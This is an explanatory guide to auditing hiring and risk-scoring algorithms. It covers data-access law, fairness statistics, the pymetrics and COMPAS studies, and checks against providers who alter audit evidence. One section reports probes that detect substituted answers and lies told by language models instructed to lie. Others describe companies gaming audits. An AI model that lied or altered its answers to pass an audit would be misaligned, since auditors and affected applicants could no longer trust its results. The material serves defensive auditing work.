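The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) also gives researchers a right to data from online platforms and search engines used each month by at least 10% of the EU's population, about 45 million people. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, lists LinkedIn among these services and reports that the Commission added ChatGPT as a search engine in August 2026. A company that breaks the Act can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

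Article 40 of the Act provides three routes to data:

- Authorities can demand data under Article 40(1), as van de Kerkhof (2025), in *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access*, explains.
- Vetted researchers can apply for non-public data under Article 40(4). The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, gives users' recommendation histories and internal documents as examples.
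- Researchers can ask the platform directly for publicly accessible data under Article 40(12).

A national regulator assesses applications for non-public data, and the regulator in the country where the platform is based makes the final decision. For most platforms, that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. Applicants must belong to an academic institution, have no commercial interests, study a "systemic risk" and show that they cannot get the data another way. They also need a data management plan, a data protection assessment and a separate application for each platform.

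The European Commission published the detailed rules in July 2025, and regulators began assessing applications that October, according to a statement published by the Belgian media regulator Medienrat (2025). *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) cites a conference talk on 16 September by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, who reported that regulators had approved none almost a year later. Public data has also been hard to get. The Weizenbaum Institute found that some platforms stalled requests or supplied poor data in the first year.

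The Act treats discrimination as a systemic risk, so researchers could in principle ask LinkedIn for data on how it recommends jobs to men and women. The Act does not give them the right to request data from a company that sells screening software to employers.

### Whether black-box testing is enough

Casper and colleagues give five reasons why black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms for a living, answers all five in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe.

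A system has too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. If a model mishandles one application in 10,000, an auditor who tries 1,000 random applications has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. With white-box access, the auditor can calculate which changes to an input would affect the output most and use that to guide the search.

O'Neil replies that she doesn't need to guess. She gets all the historical data she can from the company, or from a regulator that insists on it, and looks at how the system treated actual people. This is a good answer for systems that have been in use for some time, but a new system has no such history, and a rare failure may not have happened yet. Historical records are also a form of outside-the-box access, so O'Neil is defending a method that needs more than the ability to submit queries.

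Casper and colleagues also warn that a system can pass simple tests for discrimination while its reasoning remains biased, and that a developer who knows the tests can change the outputs on those cases alone. O'Neil says an auditor doesn't care about the reasoning as long as the system consistently passes, preferably on a battery of tests. To check that it passes consistently, the auditor has to repeat the tests, because biases that cancel out among this year's applicants may not do so next year.

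The remaining three reasons are that auditors with black-box access cannot study a system's components separately, explain its decisions reliably or help much with repairs. O'Neil largely accepts these points, but denies that any of them is a flaw. She thinks auditors should establish whether a system harms people and leave finding the cause to whoever fixes it. An auditor who was also paid for repairs would have a reason to find problems, or to find only those that could be fixed. She also dismisses explanations of algorithms as almost always nonsense, which goes too far where the law requires them. Casper and colleagues note that people in the EU may have a right to an explanation when an automated decision harms them, and an auditor can hardly check such an explanation from outputs alone.

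O'Neil's argument is stronger on how a system in use treats groups of people. Casper and colleagues are right that an audit report should state what access the auditor had. Otherwise, a reader cannot tell whether "no bias found" is based on five years of decisions or a few hundred test queries.

### An experiment on access, queries and computing power

Neither side had measured how much an auditor gains from deeper access. Goyal and colleagues did so in November 2026 by simulating three kinds of audit. In each one, a small neural network called a probe acted as the auditor. They trained it on cases with known answers and tested it on new ones, while varying three resources:

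- Access ranged from the model's final answer, through the raw score behind it, to the "hidden layers" of intermediate values, starting with the layer closest to the output.
- Data was the number of queries or recorded replies that the auditor could use.
- Computing power was the number of parameters in the probe.

They trained probes on every combination of the three and compared the results. If many queries with little access work as well as few queries with deep access, an auditor can use more queries to make up for less access. Only researchers can run this experiment, because it requires every level of access and the right answers.

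The first task was to estimate a demographic parity gap. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models on invented data, pushing some towards a large gap and others towards a small one. Each model took five numbers, one of which was the person's group, and output a yes or no. The probe estimated the gap from between 4 and 100 queries, half from each group.

They measured the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the estimate and the true gap. If three models have true gaps of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 and estimated gaps of 0.13, 0.18 and 0.31, the errors are 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, and their mean is 0.02.

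Deeper access reduced this error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes with at least 10,000 parameters, and larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10.

The result for queries agrees with ordinary statistics. If both selection rates are near 50% and an auditor splits n queries equally between two groups, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.25 ÷ (n/2) + 0.25 ÷ (n/2)) = 1 ÷ √n

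This is 0.5 with 4 queries, 0.1 with 100 and 0.01 with 10,000. Seeing the hidden layers barely changes this, because the gap is a difference between average outputs. A hiring model can process 10,000 applications quickly, so a real auditor may be able to make far more than the 100 queries in the experiment.

The apparent benefit of computing power may come mostly from the probe's design. With 100 queries, the smallest probes had only one artificial neuron in each layer to handle 5,450 input values. An auditor can calculate the difference between two selection rates without a probe.

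In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The probe had to detect the substitution from a single reply. Goyal and colleagues used 1,500 small models and made the substitutions hard to spot by choosing inputs that resembled the original but for which the model made the opposite decision with similar confidence.

The measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen substituted reply as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing at random, and 1 is perfect.

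When the probe had access only to yes-or-no predictions, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, however many queries or parameters it had. A "no" looks the same whichever applicant it belongs to. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. Together these gains raised the average to about 0.69, so even with full access the typical probe ranked roughly three in ten pairs wrongly. More queries helped, up to about 100 per model, but only when the probe had access to more than the prediction.

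These numbers depend heavily on how carefully the developer cheats. In an earlier version, the substitutes were the most similar inputs with the opposite decision. The model was unsure about most of them, and their raw scores were enough for near-perfect detection.

The third task was to detect lies by four large language models from their replies. An auditor might face a similar task with a tool that uses a language model to explain rejections. With only the text and word probabilities, training on 3,000 example conversations gave an average AUROC of 0.90. With access to one hidden layer, 100 conversations gave 0.92 and 3,000 gave 0.98. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. But these probes were trained on examples of models instructed to lie about simple facts. On other kinds of lies, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and more training examples often lowered it further. An auditor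 should not rely on such a probe to judge a model's stated reasons for rejecting someone.

| | Fairness gap | Substituted answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Mean error (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
| Deeper access | Improves by 0.01 to 0.03 | Essential | First hidden layer adds 0.13 |
| More data | Improves by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Helps up to about 100 queries, given deeper access | Adds 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them |
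| Larger probe | Improves by 0.02 to 0.10 | Rarely helps | Adds at most 0.035 with 3,000 conversations |

The first two tasks used tiny models and invented people. A real hiring model may have hundreds of inputs, and these usually don't include the applicant's group, so the auditor must find out or infer it. The probe was also trained on more than a thousand similar models whose true gaps were known, which no auditor of a commercial product has. The main charts show the best of 64 runs for each combination, which makes every kind of audit look somewhat better than a single attempt would, so the pattern is more useful than the exact numbers.

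### Matching access to the question

The experiment suggests that an auditor can decide what to ask for by imagining two systems, one with the suspected problem and one without it, and considering whether the available evidence would differ between them. If it would not, more queries cannot help and the auditor needs another kind of access, as was the case for substituted answers when the probe saw only predictions. The auditor needs more data if the evidence would differ but chance could hide the difference, as with the fairness gap.

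| Question | Where a difference would appear | Access to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model select one group less often? | Its decisions | Black-box access with realistic applications before launch, and the employer's logs afterwards |
| Does a name affect the result? | Scores for matched résumés | Black-box access, with raw scores if possible |
| Is the target biased? | Training labels and instructions | Outside-the-box access |
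| Do recruiters overrule the model more often for one group? | Records of what happened after scoring | Outside-the-box access |
| Can an unusual application cause a failure? | A few outputs among a huge number | White-box access, to direct the search |
| Did the answers come from this model and these inputs? | Raw scores and internal values | At least grey-box access, or a separate check on the answers |

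An audit often needs more than one kind of access. Researchers found the US health algorithm's unequal treatment of patients by comparing its scores with medical records, but to explain it, they also had to know that the algorithm was designed to predict cost.

The same reasoning helps when a provider claims trade secrecy. If the auditor wants to know whether a hiring model selects fewer women, the provider can reasonably withhold the parameters and offer more queries instead. It has much less reason to withhold a one-line description of what the model was trained to predict. An employer that refuses to share its decision logs, even with names removed and access limited to a secure room, is withholding the evidence that would best answer the question.

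## Measuring whether outcomes differ between groups

An auditor who has an employer's decision log and knows each applicant's group can calculate selection rates in minutes. It takes longer to decide which rates to compare and whether a difference between them could be due to chance.

### The order of work

The auditor should make the main choices before seeing any results, because afterwards it is easy to find a measure on which the system passes, or one on which it fails.

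1. State the expectation, for example that the model advances Black and White applicants for the same job at similar rates.
2. Choose a measure, such as the impact ratio, and the value that will count as a failure.
3. Fix the unit of analysis, which could be one job, one employer or all of a vendor's clients.
4. Decide how small a difference the audit needs to detect, and work out how many people that requires.
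5. Run the test.
6. Report the difference with its margin of uncertainty, and list any groups that were too small to judge.

### Whether the difference could be chance

Take the hiring model that advanced 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The usual check is the two-proportion z-test, which compares the gap with the gaps that chance would produce if both groups had the same underlying rate. The overall rate is 90 ÷ 200 = 0.45, so

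z = (0.50 − 0.40) ÷ √(0.45 × 0.55 × (1/100 + 1/100)) = 0.10 ÷ 0.070 = 1.42

By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96 in either direction, because chance alone would produce a value that extreme only 5% of the time. Chance would produce a value at least as extreme as 1.42 about 16% of the time. This 16% is the p-value, and it is too high for the gap to count as significant.

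The difference is not statistically significant, but the model could still be unfair. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 4 points in the women's favour to 24 points in the men's, and the interval for the impact ratio runs from 0.59 to 1.09. The data are consistent with both equal treatment and a severe disadvantage for women, and reporting only "no significant difference" would leave out the second possibility.

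The audit was too small. If the true rates are 50% and 40%, a test with 100 people per group has only about a 29% chance of finding a significant gap. Auditors usually aim for 80%, which is called the power of the test. The number needed in each group is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.60) ÷ 0.10² = 384

where 0.84 is the value that corresponds to 80% power. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so the auditor should plan for roughly 390 people per group. Detecting a gap half as large, between 50% and 45%, takes about four times as many.

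In very large samples, even a small gap can be statistically significant. If a model advances 50% of 10,000 men and 48% of 10,000 women, z is 2.8 and the gap is significant, but the impact ratio is 0.96. Many auditors therefore report adverse impact only when the gap is significant and the ratio is below 0.8.

Sampling error usually matters even when an employer's log contains every applicant, because the auditor usually wants to know how the model will treat next year's applicants too, and this year's are only a sample of the people who might apply.

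### Groups too small to judge

Auditors often need to look at smaller groups, such as Black women over 50, for which they often have little data. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, criticise applying one fixed threshold to every group, because this treats a group of 10 people the same as one of 10,000. They use a large-sample test like the one above only if each group has at least 30 people selected and 30 rejected.

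Below that, they use a Bayesian method. It starts by treating all selection rates as equally plausible, then updates their plausibility using the data. It then draws thousands of pairs of plausible rates for the two groups and records the gap in each pair. If the middle 95% of these gaps does not include zero, the difference is significant. For 5 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women, that range runs from about 30 percentage points in the women's favour to about 45 in the men's, so the data provide almost no information about whether the selection rates differ.

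Some groups are so small that no result could be statistically significant. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a system rejects half of all people, it has to reject at least 9 members of a group of 10 before the auditor can conclude that it disadvantages them. If it rejects 90% of all people, the auditor can't reach that conclusion for a group of fewer than 35, even if the system rejects every member. An auditor examining hiring for a popular job, where one applicant in ten advances, should work out these limits before promising results for every group.

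The paper treats the four-fifths rule as a 20-percentage-point limit on the gap between two rates, but the rule applies to their ratio. If a model advances 10% of men and 5% of women, the gap is only 5 points, within the paper's limit, but the impact ratio is 0.5, below the four-fifths threshold.

When the numbers for one job are too small to be reliable, the EEOC guidelines allow evidence from a longer period, or from other places that used the same procedure in the same way and in similar circumstances. Under the guidelines, if an employer has no records of impact and employs fewer people from a group than the labour market would suggest, the agencies may infer that its selection process has an adverse impact.

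### Real decisions and matched test cases

Real decisions show what happened to applicants, but the groups may differ in ways that matter for the job. Suppose 80 of 100 men who apply for electricians' jobs hold the licence, compared with 20 of 100 women. In both groups, the model advances 75% of licence holders and 10% of everyone else. It therefore advances 62 men (60 + 2) and 23 women (15 + 8), an impact ratio of 0.37, even though men and women with the same licence status have the same chance of advancing.

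The auditor can deal with this by comparing men and women separately among licence holders and among people without a licence. Separate comparisons become impractical when there are many relevant features. Ferrara describes a statistical method for rankings whose formula the auditor cannot see. It removes the parts of the ranking and of group membership that the legitimate features can predict, then tests whether the remaining parts are still related.

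The auditor has to decide which features are legitimate to adjust for. Adjusting for whether applicants hold a licence is reasonable if the job requires one, but adjusting for an unbroken career would hide the disadvantage that a rejected mother is complaining about. A careful auditor reports the unadjusted figure first, then shows how each adjustment changes it.

Matched test cases avoid the problem because the auditor controls every difference between them. Suppose an auditor submits 200 résumés to a screening model twice, once under the name Emily and once under the name Lakisha. Both versions advance in 70 cases and neither does in 100. Only the Emily version advances in 22 cases, and only the Lakisha version in 8. The selection rates are 92 ÷ 200 = 46% and 78 ÷ 200 = 39%, and the two-proportion test again gives z = 1.42.

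That test is the wrong one here, because it allows for chance differences between two separate sets of people, and these are the same résumés. Only the 30 pairs with different results carry information about the name. If the name made no difference, the 30 would split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they are from doing so:

z = (22 − 8) ÷ √(22 + 8) = 2.56

The gap is significant, even with far fewer cases than a comparison of real applicants would need. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, the auditor can be certain that the name changed the outcome in those 30 cases. The auditor still doesn't know whether other résumés and names would give similar results.

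A model that passes this test can still have a low impact ratio among real applicants, for instance if it ignores names but lowers scores for career breaks. The method also works better for some types of screening than others. An auditor can easily change the name on a résumé, but cannot easily invent how a Black or White applicant would play an online game. Real decisions are therefore better evidence for a vendor such as pymetrics, whose models score applicants on their play.

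### How pooling hides a gap

A vendor's log covers many jobs, and the auditor has to choose whether to analyse them together. In this example, the vendor screens applicants for two jobs:

| | White applicants passed | Black applicants passed | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 100 of 200 (50%) | 70 of 200 (35%) | 0.70 | 3.0 |
| Job 2 | 480 of 800 (60%) | 480 of 800 (60%) | 1.00 | 0 |
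| Both jobs | 580 of 1,000 (58%) | 550 of 1,000 (55%) | 0.95 | 1.4 |

The model for job 1 has a ratio well below four-fifths, and the gap is too large to be chance. If Black applicants for job 1 had passed at the same rate as White applicants, 30 more of them would have passed. Pooling the figures hides this problem because the larger job outweighs job 1, so the pooled ratio is close to 1 and the gap is not significant.

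Gaps in opposite directions can cancel out completely. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs.

Pooling can also create a gap that doesn't exist within any single job. Suppose one job passes 20% of each group and another passes 60%. If 200 White and 800 Black people apply for the first, and 800 White and 200 Black people apply for the second, the pooled pass rates are 52% and 28%. The ratio is 0.54 only because most Black applicants applied for the job with the lower pass rate and most White applicants applied for the other. Neither model caused this gap, though it might deserve its own investigation, for instance into how the employer advertises its jobs.

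The EEOC guidelines refer to the selection process "for a job", so the job is the natural unit of analysis. Pooling jobs is reasonable when the same model screens similar applicants for similar jobs. An auditor who pools jobs should still publish the figures for each job.

### Testing many jobs at once

An auditor who analyses each job separately runs many tests, and some will be significant by chance. If the auditor tests 100 jobs in which the groups have equal chances, about five will show a significant gap at the 5% level.

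A common remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The auditor lists the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit, which is its position in the list divided by the number of tests, times 0.05. Here is the calculation for five jobs:

| Job | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.012 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.025 | 0.03 |
| D | 0.045 | 0.04 |
| E | 0.300 | 0.05 |

The auditor finds the last job whose p-value is within its limit, which is C, and reports C and the jobs above it. Without the correction, the auditor would also have reported D. The correction is designed to keep false alarms to an average of 5% or less of the jobs reported.

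Correcting for multiple comparisons can also hide real gaps, so the uncorrected results are worth publishing too. A regulator deciding which employers to investigate may prefer the longer, uncorrected list, because a false alarm only creates some extra work. An auditor who accuses a named employer needs stronger evidence.

### Three studies of pymetrics

Three studies have examined whether pymetrics' models disadvantage any group, and they reached different conclusions mainly because they tested different expectations.

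The company's own researchers calculated selection rates across all applications and found no group with an impact ratio below 0.8.

The second was the 2021 study that pymetrics funded, which covered seven models. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues) lists eight authors, four of whom worked for pymetrics. The audit report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* (Wilson, Mislove and colleagues), describes the claim at issue, which was pymetrics' statement that it checked each model against the four-fifths rule before deployment and retrained it if necessary. Confirming this shows that the company followed its procedure, but not how the models treated applicants once employers were using them.

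Bommasani and colleagues published the third study in 2026. They obtained pymetrics' records of 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Their data agreement gave the company 30 days to read a draft and require them to remove its confidential information. The company could also delay publication for another 30 days to file a patent, and it could require the report to describe any efforts to fix a problem. It could not otherwise change or block the findings.

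These are good terms for a study that depends on a company's cooperation, but they have weaknesses. Either side could end the agreement on 30 days' notice, which might have given pymetrics some influence during the study. The researchers also could not share the data and had to delete it when the agreement ended, so outsiders cannot rerun the analysis without asking pymetrics for the data.

Bommasani and colleagues first pooled all the applications, as pymetrics had, and got a similar result. The models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, and the ratio for every other group was also above 0.8. They then analysed each position separately, leaving out those with fewer than 30 applicants who had stated their race. They counted a position as showing adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and z was at least 1.96.

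| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The correction removed most of the findings for Hispanic applicants but fewer than half of those for Black applicants. The 10.6% is a share of the 772 positions tested, out of 1,746 in the data. Many of the tested positions were probably too small to show anything but a very large gap.

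The affected positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants, and 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. If the models had recommended every group at the rate of the most successful group in those positions, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

The results also varied with occupation and sex. Adverse impact on Black applicants appeared in 16.7% of computing and mathematical positions but 3.1% of sales positions. Women as a whole did worse in 17 positions (1.75%). Black women did worse in 8.5% of positions, which received 44% of their applications. Reporting results separately for women and for Black applicants would not have shown how concentrated the problem was.

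The contradiction with the 2021 audit may be smaller than it looks. A model can pass a check on test data before launch and then fail on real applicants, who may play the games differently from the people in the vendor's database. A ratio of 0.82 in a small test sample is also weak evidence that the true ratio is above 0.8. Pymetrics could have found the problem itself by repeating its check for each position after deployment.

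### What the study of pymetrics leaves open

About 60% of the applicants had no recorded race. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they therefore underestimated the adverse impact, because complete data would have added affected applicants and made more positions large enough to test. An underestimate is likely if the applicants with missing data resemble the others, but that resemblance is an assumption. The earlier example of 400 non-respondents showed that missing answers can move a ratio far in either direction.

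Pymetrics advised the researchers to use the 0.5 threshold, but some clients sorted applicants into three or five levels. The researchers also could not see whom employers finally hired. They argue that employers were very unlikely to consider people whom the model had not recommended, since the average position had 2,404 applications. Even so, the study measures one stage of hiring, while the EEOC guidelines start with the final result.

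The study had no measure of job performance, so it could not show whether the models picked good workers or whether a different model would have done so with less adverse impact. It also applied an American standard to applicants from around the world, and the most common city in the data was London.

Stanford HAI's article, a summary by the researchers, makes a stronger claim than the paper: that hiring tools "increase racial bias". The study did not compare pymetrics with what the same employers did before they used it. The article also reports that 26% of Black applicants applied to affected positions, whereas the paper gives 26% of applications and 31% of applicants.

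### The same people rejected again and again

Because every applicant in the pymetrics data had a unique ID, Bommasani and colleagues could follow one person across several employers. Among those who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. The models rejected an average of 41.8% of applications to a position. If the four decisions were independent and each had that rejection rate, about 3% of these applicants would be rejected all four times (0.418⁴ = 0.03). The researchers also made a more careful comparison using each position's actual rejection rate, and again found that rejection from every position was more common than chance would explain.

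Pymetrics stored an applicant's game results and reused them for any application within 330 days, so one poor session could count against the person at several companies. In 42 cases, different employers also used the same model, which gave the same applicant the same score each time.

For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The rate of complete rejection in that experiment was close to what would be expected if decisions were independent. The comparison is imperfect because the experiment covered only entry-level jobs and the researchers had to decide which invented résumés to count as the same person.

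The researchers also asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through 495 models. All 939 people with usable results were recommended by at least 52 models. But people rarely apply for that many jobs. When the researchers limited the simulation to jobs that attracted similar applicants, a person needed 25 applications to reduce the chance of being rejected every time to below 0.1%. If the models' decisions had been independent, 10 applications would have been enough.

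The headline figure is that 4% of people who applied to ten positions failed at all of them. That is about 21 people, since only 522 made exactly ten applications. Most applicants (84%) applied just once. The study cannot show that these rejections were mistakes, since a good test would also reject an unsuitable person repeatedly.

The finding still matters when choosing whether to measure outcomes by position or by person. An auditor who checks each position separately could find equal selection rates in all of them even if the same few people were rejected for every job. To detect this, the auditor has to count each person's outcomes across employers, and usually only the vendor has that data.

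### Why error-rate measures conflict

Selection rates do not measure whether the decisions were right. Other measures do, but they can contradict each other, as they did in the dispute over COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend.

Four quantities matter here:

- The base rate is the share of a group who reoffend.
- Precision is the share of the people labelled high risk who go on to reoffend.
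- The miss rate is the share of reoffenders whom the program labelled low risk.
- The false positive rate is the share of people who did not reoffend whom the program labelled high risk.

ProPublica compared false positive rates and miss rates, and found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to be labeled high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, compared precision and found it similar for both groups. Flores and colleagues confirmed that the scores were calibrated, so a given score meant a similar risk in both groups.

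Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that all these findings could be true at once, because the quantities obey an equation:

false positive rate = base rate ÷ (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × (1 − miss rate)

If two groups have different base rates but the same precision and miss rate, their false positive rates have to differ. Suppose precision is 0.6 and the miss rate is 0.35 for both groups, while the base rates are 0.5 and 0.3. With 1,200 people in each group, the numbers are:

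| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 600 | 360 |
| Reoffenders labelled high risk (65%) | 390 | 234 |
| Everyone labelled high risk | 650 | 390 |
| Wrongly labelled high risk (40% of the row above) | 260 | 156 |
| Do not reoffend | 600 | 840 |
| False positive rate | 260 ÷ 600 = 0.43 | 156 ÷ 840 = 0.19 |

A high-risk label is equally reliable in both groups, but a member of group A who does not reoffend is more than twice as likely to receive one. To lower group A's false positive rate to 0.19 with the same precision, the program would have to miss 72% of the group's reoffenders. To lower it that far with the same miss rate, precision would have to rise to 0.78, and a high-risk label would then be more reliable for group A than for the other group. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

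The data from Broward County, Florida, covered 3,696 Black and 2,454 White defendants, whose recorded rates of reoffending were 51% and 39% respectively. Because these rates differed, some conflict between measures was unavoidable at any cut-off where precision was equal. But the rates depend on recorded offences, so any bias in policing affects every measure that relies on them.

Chouldechova also calculated how unequal false positive rates would affect sentences. If all high-risk defendants receive one sentence and the rest receive a shorter one, the average sentences of non-reoffenders in two groups differ by the difference between the two sentences times the difference between the groups' false positive rates. With sentences of 12 and 6 months, non-reoffenders in group A would spend 6 × (0.43 − 0.19), or about 1.4 months, longer in prison on average than those in group B.

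### Choosing a measure and defending it

An auditor cannot determine by calculation which measure of fairness is right. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, and a system that meets a statistical criterion can still have unequal effects, depending on how people use it. But an auditor can give reasons for choosing a measure, starting with how the system's decisions affect people.

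If a high-risk label leads to a longer sentence, the worst error is to label someone who would not have reoffended, so the auditor should compare false positive rates between groups. If the label leads to extra support, the false negative rate matters more, because the people harmed are those who needed support and did not get it. A US tool for federal offenders under supervision is meant to identify people for extra support, as was the hospital algorithm that selected patients for extra care.

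The available data limit the choice too:

| Measure compared between groups | What the auditor must know besides each person's group |
|---|---|
| Selection rate | Who was selected |
| Precision | What happened to the people selected |
| Miss rate and false positive rate | What happened, or would have happened, to everyone |
| Calibration | The scores, and what happened to people at each score |

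In hiring, nobody knows how rejected applicants would have performed, so an auditor can seldom calculate a miss rate. Selection rates are usually the practical starting point. Chouldechova considers them well suited to employment, where the law may require similar rates or an employer may want them, but hard to justify for predicting crime. If the employer defends a low impact ratio with a validation study, the auditor can also examine the study.

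The legal basis for this approach in the United States is now in dispute. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the federal government, concluded that the EEOC's guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The department explains that under this opinion an employer only has to show that a practice is reasonable or useful, or serves a valid business purpose. Someone who challenges the practice must show that it specifically caused the unequal outcome and identify an equally effective alternative with less unequal results.

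The statute itself has not changed. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains that applicants and state agencies can still bring cases based on unequal outcomes. The EEOC also plans to drop the requirement that employers keep selection records by race, sex and ethnicity, which would leave auditors with less data to analyse.

An auditor in the United States should therefore not rely on the four-fifths rule alone. It is more useful to measure the screening model separately from the rest of the hiring process, and to test whether another cut-off or another version of the model would select equally good workers with less adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues could measure the model separately, but they could not test these alternatives.

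Before opening the data, the auditor should write down which measure they chose and why, and give the plan to someone outside the company being audited. If the results later lead the auditor to prefer a different measure, the report can include both, with the date of the change. The report should also give the results for the main measures the auditor rejected. A reader who cares more about missed reoffenders than false alarms, or more about one job than the company's average, needs those figures to reach a different conclusion.

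## Checking that the tested system is the one in use

An audit result may not hold for the people an employer rejects next month, even if the auditor chose the right measure, collected enough cases and calculated the gap correctly. The provider may have changed the model since the test, or the test cases may differ from the real ones. The auditee may also have given the auditor selected or altered evidence.

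The second problem can arise without dishonesty. Suppose a model advances 50% of men, 50% of women without a career break and 10% of women with one. If 2% of the women in the test data have had a break, the selection rate for women is 0.98 × 0.50 + 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.492, and the impact ratio is 0.98. If 30% of the women who apply have had a break, their selection rate is 0.38 and the ratio is 0.76.

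Vadlamani and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose diesel cars ran cleaner in emissions tests than on the road, as an example of selected or altered evidence. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 Reuters report on Meta's public library of advertisements, which found that Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to find scams, ran the same searches and deleted the adverts that came up. Honest mistakes can do similar damage. The paper also mentions a platform that changed its algorithm without notice during a study, and errors in shared data that undermined published research.

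### Fixing the version

The provider can rule out unnoticed changes by committing to one version before the audit starts. It puts the model's parameters, the code that prepares each application and the cut-off into one package, adds a secret random string to prevent anyone from guessing the contents, and gives the auditor a hash of the package. Changing any part would change the hash, so the provider cannot later claim that a different model was the one audited. The package includes the cut-off because raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 can change the impact ratio even when the parameters stay the same.

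The hash does not show that the employer used this file. To check this, the auditor reruns the file on a random sample of applications from the decision log and compares the new scores with the logged ones. If 1% of the logged scores came from another model and differ from the audited model's, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.95).

The auditor, not the employer, should choose the 300 entries, using a public random number generated after the employer has handed over a hash of the complete log. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, suggest using lottery results for a similar purpose.

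Sampling cannot find decisions that the employer never logged, but the auditor can compare the number of log entries with an outside count, such as the number of confirmation emails a job site sent. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) has the people affected supply the evidence. In hiring, each applicant would receive a signed decision and send the auditor a hash of the application and the result. The hash reveals neither, but it lets the auditor detect any later change to that record by the employer. The design assumes that nobody invents fake applicants and that none of the parties collude.

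### Using fresh and independent cases

If the provider knows the test cases while it is still adjusting the model, a good result on those cases is weak evidence of how the model will perform on others. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed nine schemes for certifying models cryptographically and found six at least partly vulnerable to this kind of problem. It proposes that the provider first commit to the model, that the auditor then draw fresh cases at random, and that the provider run the model on them only after that.

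They also calculate how many cases this takes when the auditor checks a model's error rate against a limit. With 10,000 fresh cases, a model within the limit has less than a 0.1% chance of failing, and one that exceeds it by more than four percentage points has less than a 0.1% chance of passing. Narrowing the margin to two points takes 40,000 cases.

When people must judge each output, for instance whether a generated interview summary is accurate, the provider can do most of the judging and the auditor can recheck a few cases. If the provider's reported accuracy on the sample is wrong by two percentage points, at least 2% of its judgements must be wrong, and 150 random rechecks have a 95% chance of finding one. Couteau and colleagues prove that this help does not reduce the number of fresh real cases the auditor must collect. Synthetic cases are easier to obtain, but the result then applies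 to the synthetic applicants rather than to real ones.

### Comparing the auditor's answers with other people's

An auditor who receives every answer through a special account tests only what that account returns, which may differ from what other users get. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that an auditor whose only source of answers is one such account cannot detect altered answers if they meet the fairness limit.

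The auditor therefore needs a second source. Real applicants who consent can supply their applications and the results they received, and the auditor can submit the same applications through the audit channel. Any difference in the results needs an explanation, which may be innocent, such as a system update between the two submissions or a recruiter who overruled the score.

These applications work as check cases, because the auditor already knows the right answers. If the provider has altered a share s of its answers and cannot recognise the check cases, the chance that k of them will expose it is

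1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

If 5% of answers are altered, 50 check cases have a 92% chance of detecting it. If 0.5% are altered, the chance is only 22%. Even that small a share can affect the result. Godinot and colleagues calculate that in an audit of 400 people, half from each group, altering two answers, or 0.5%, can change the gap between the groups by one percentage point.

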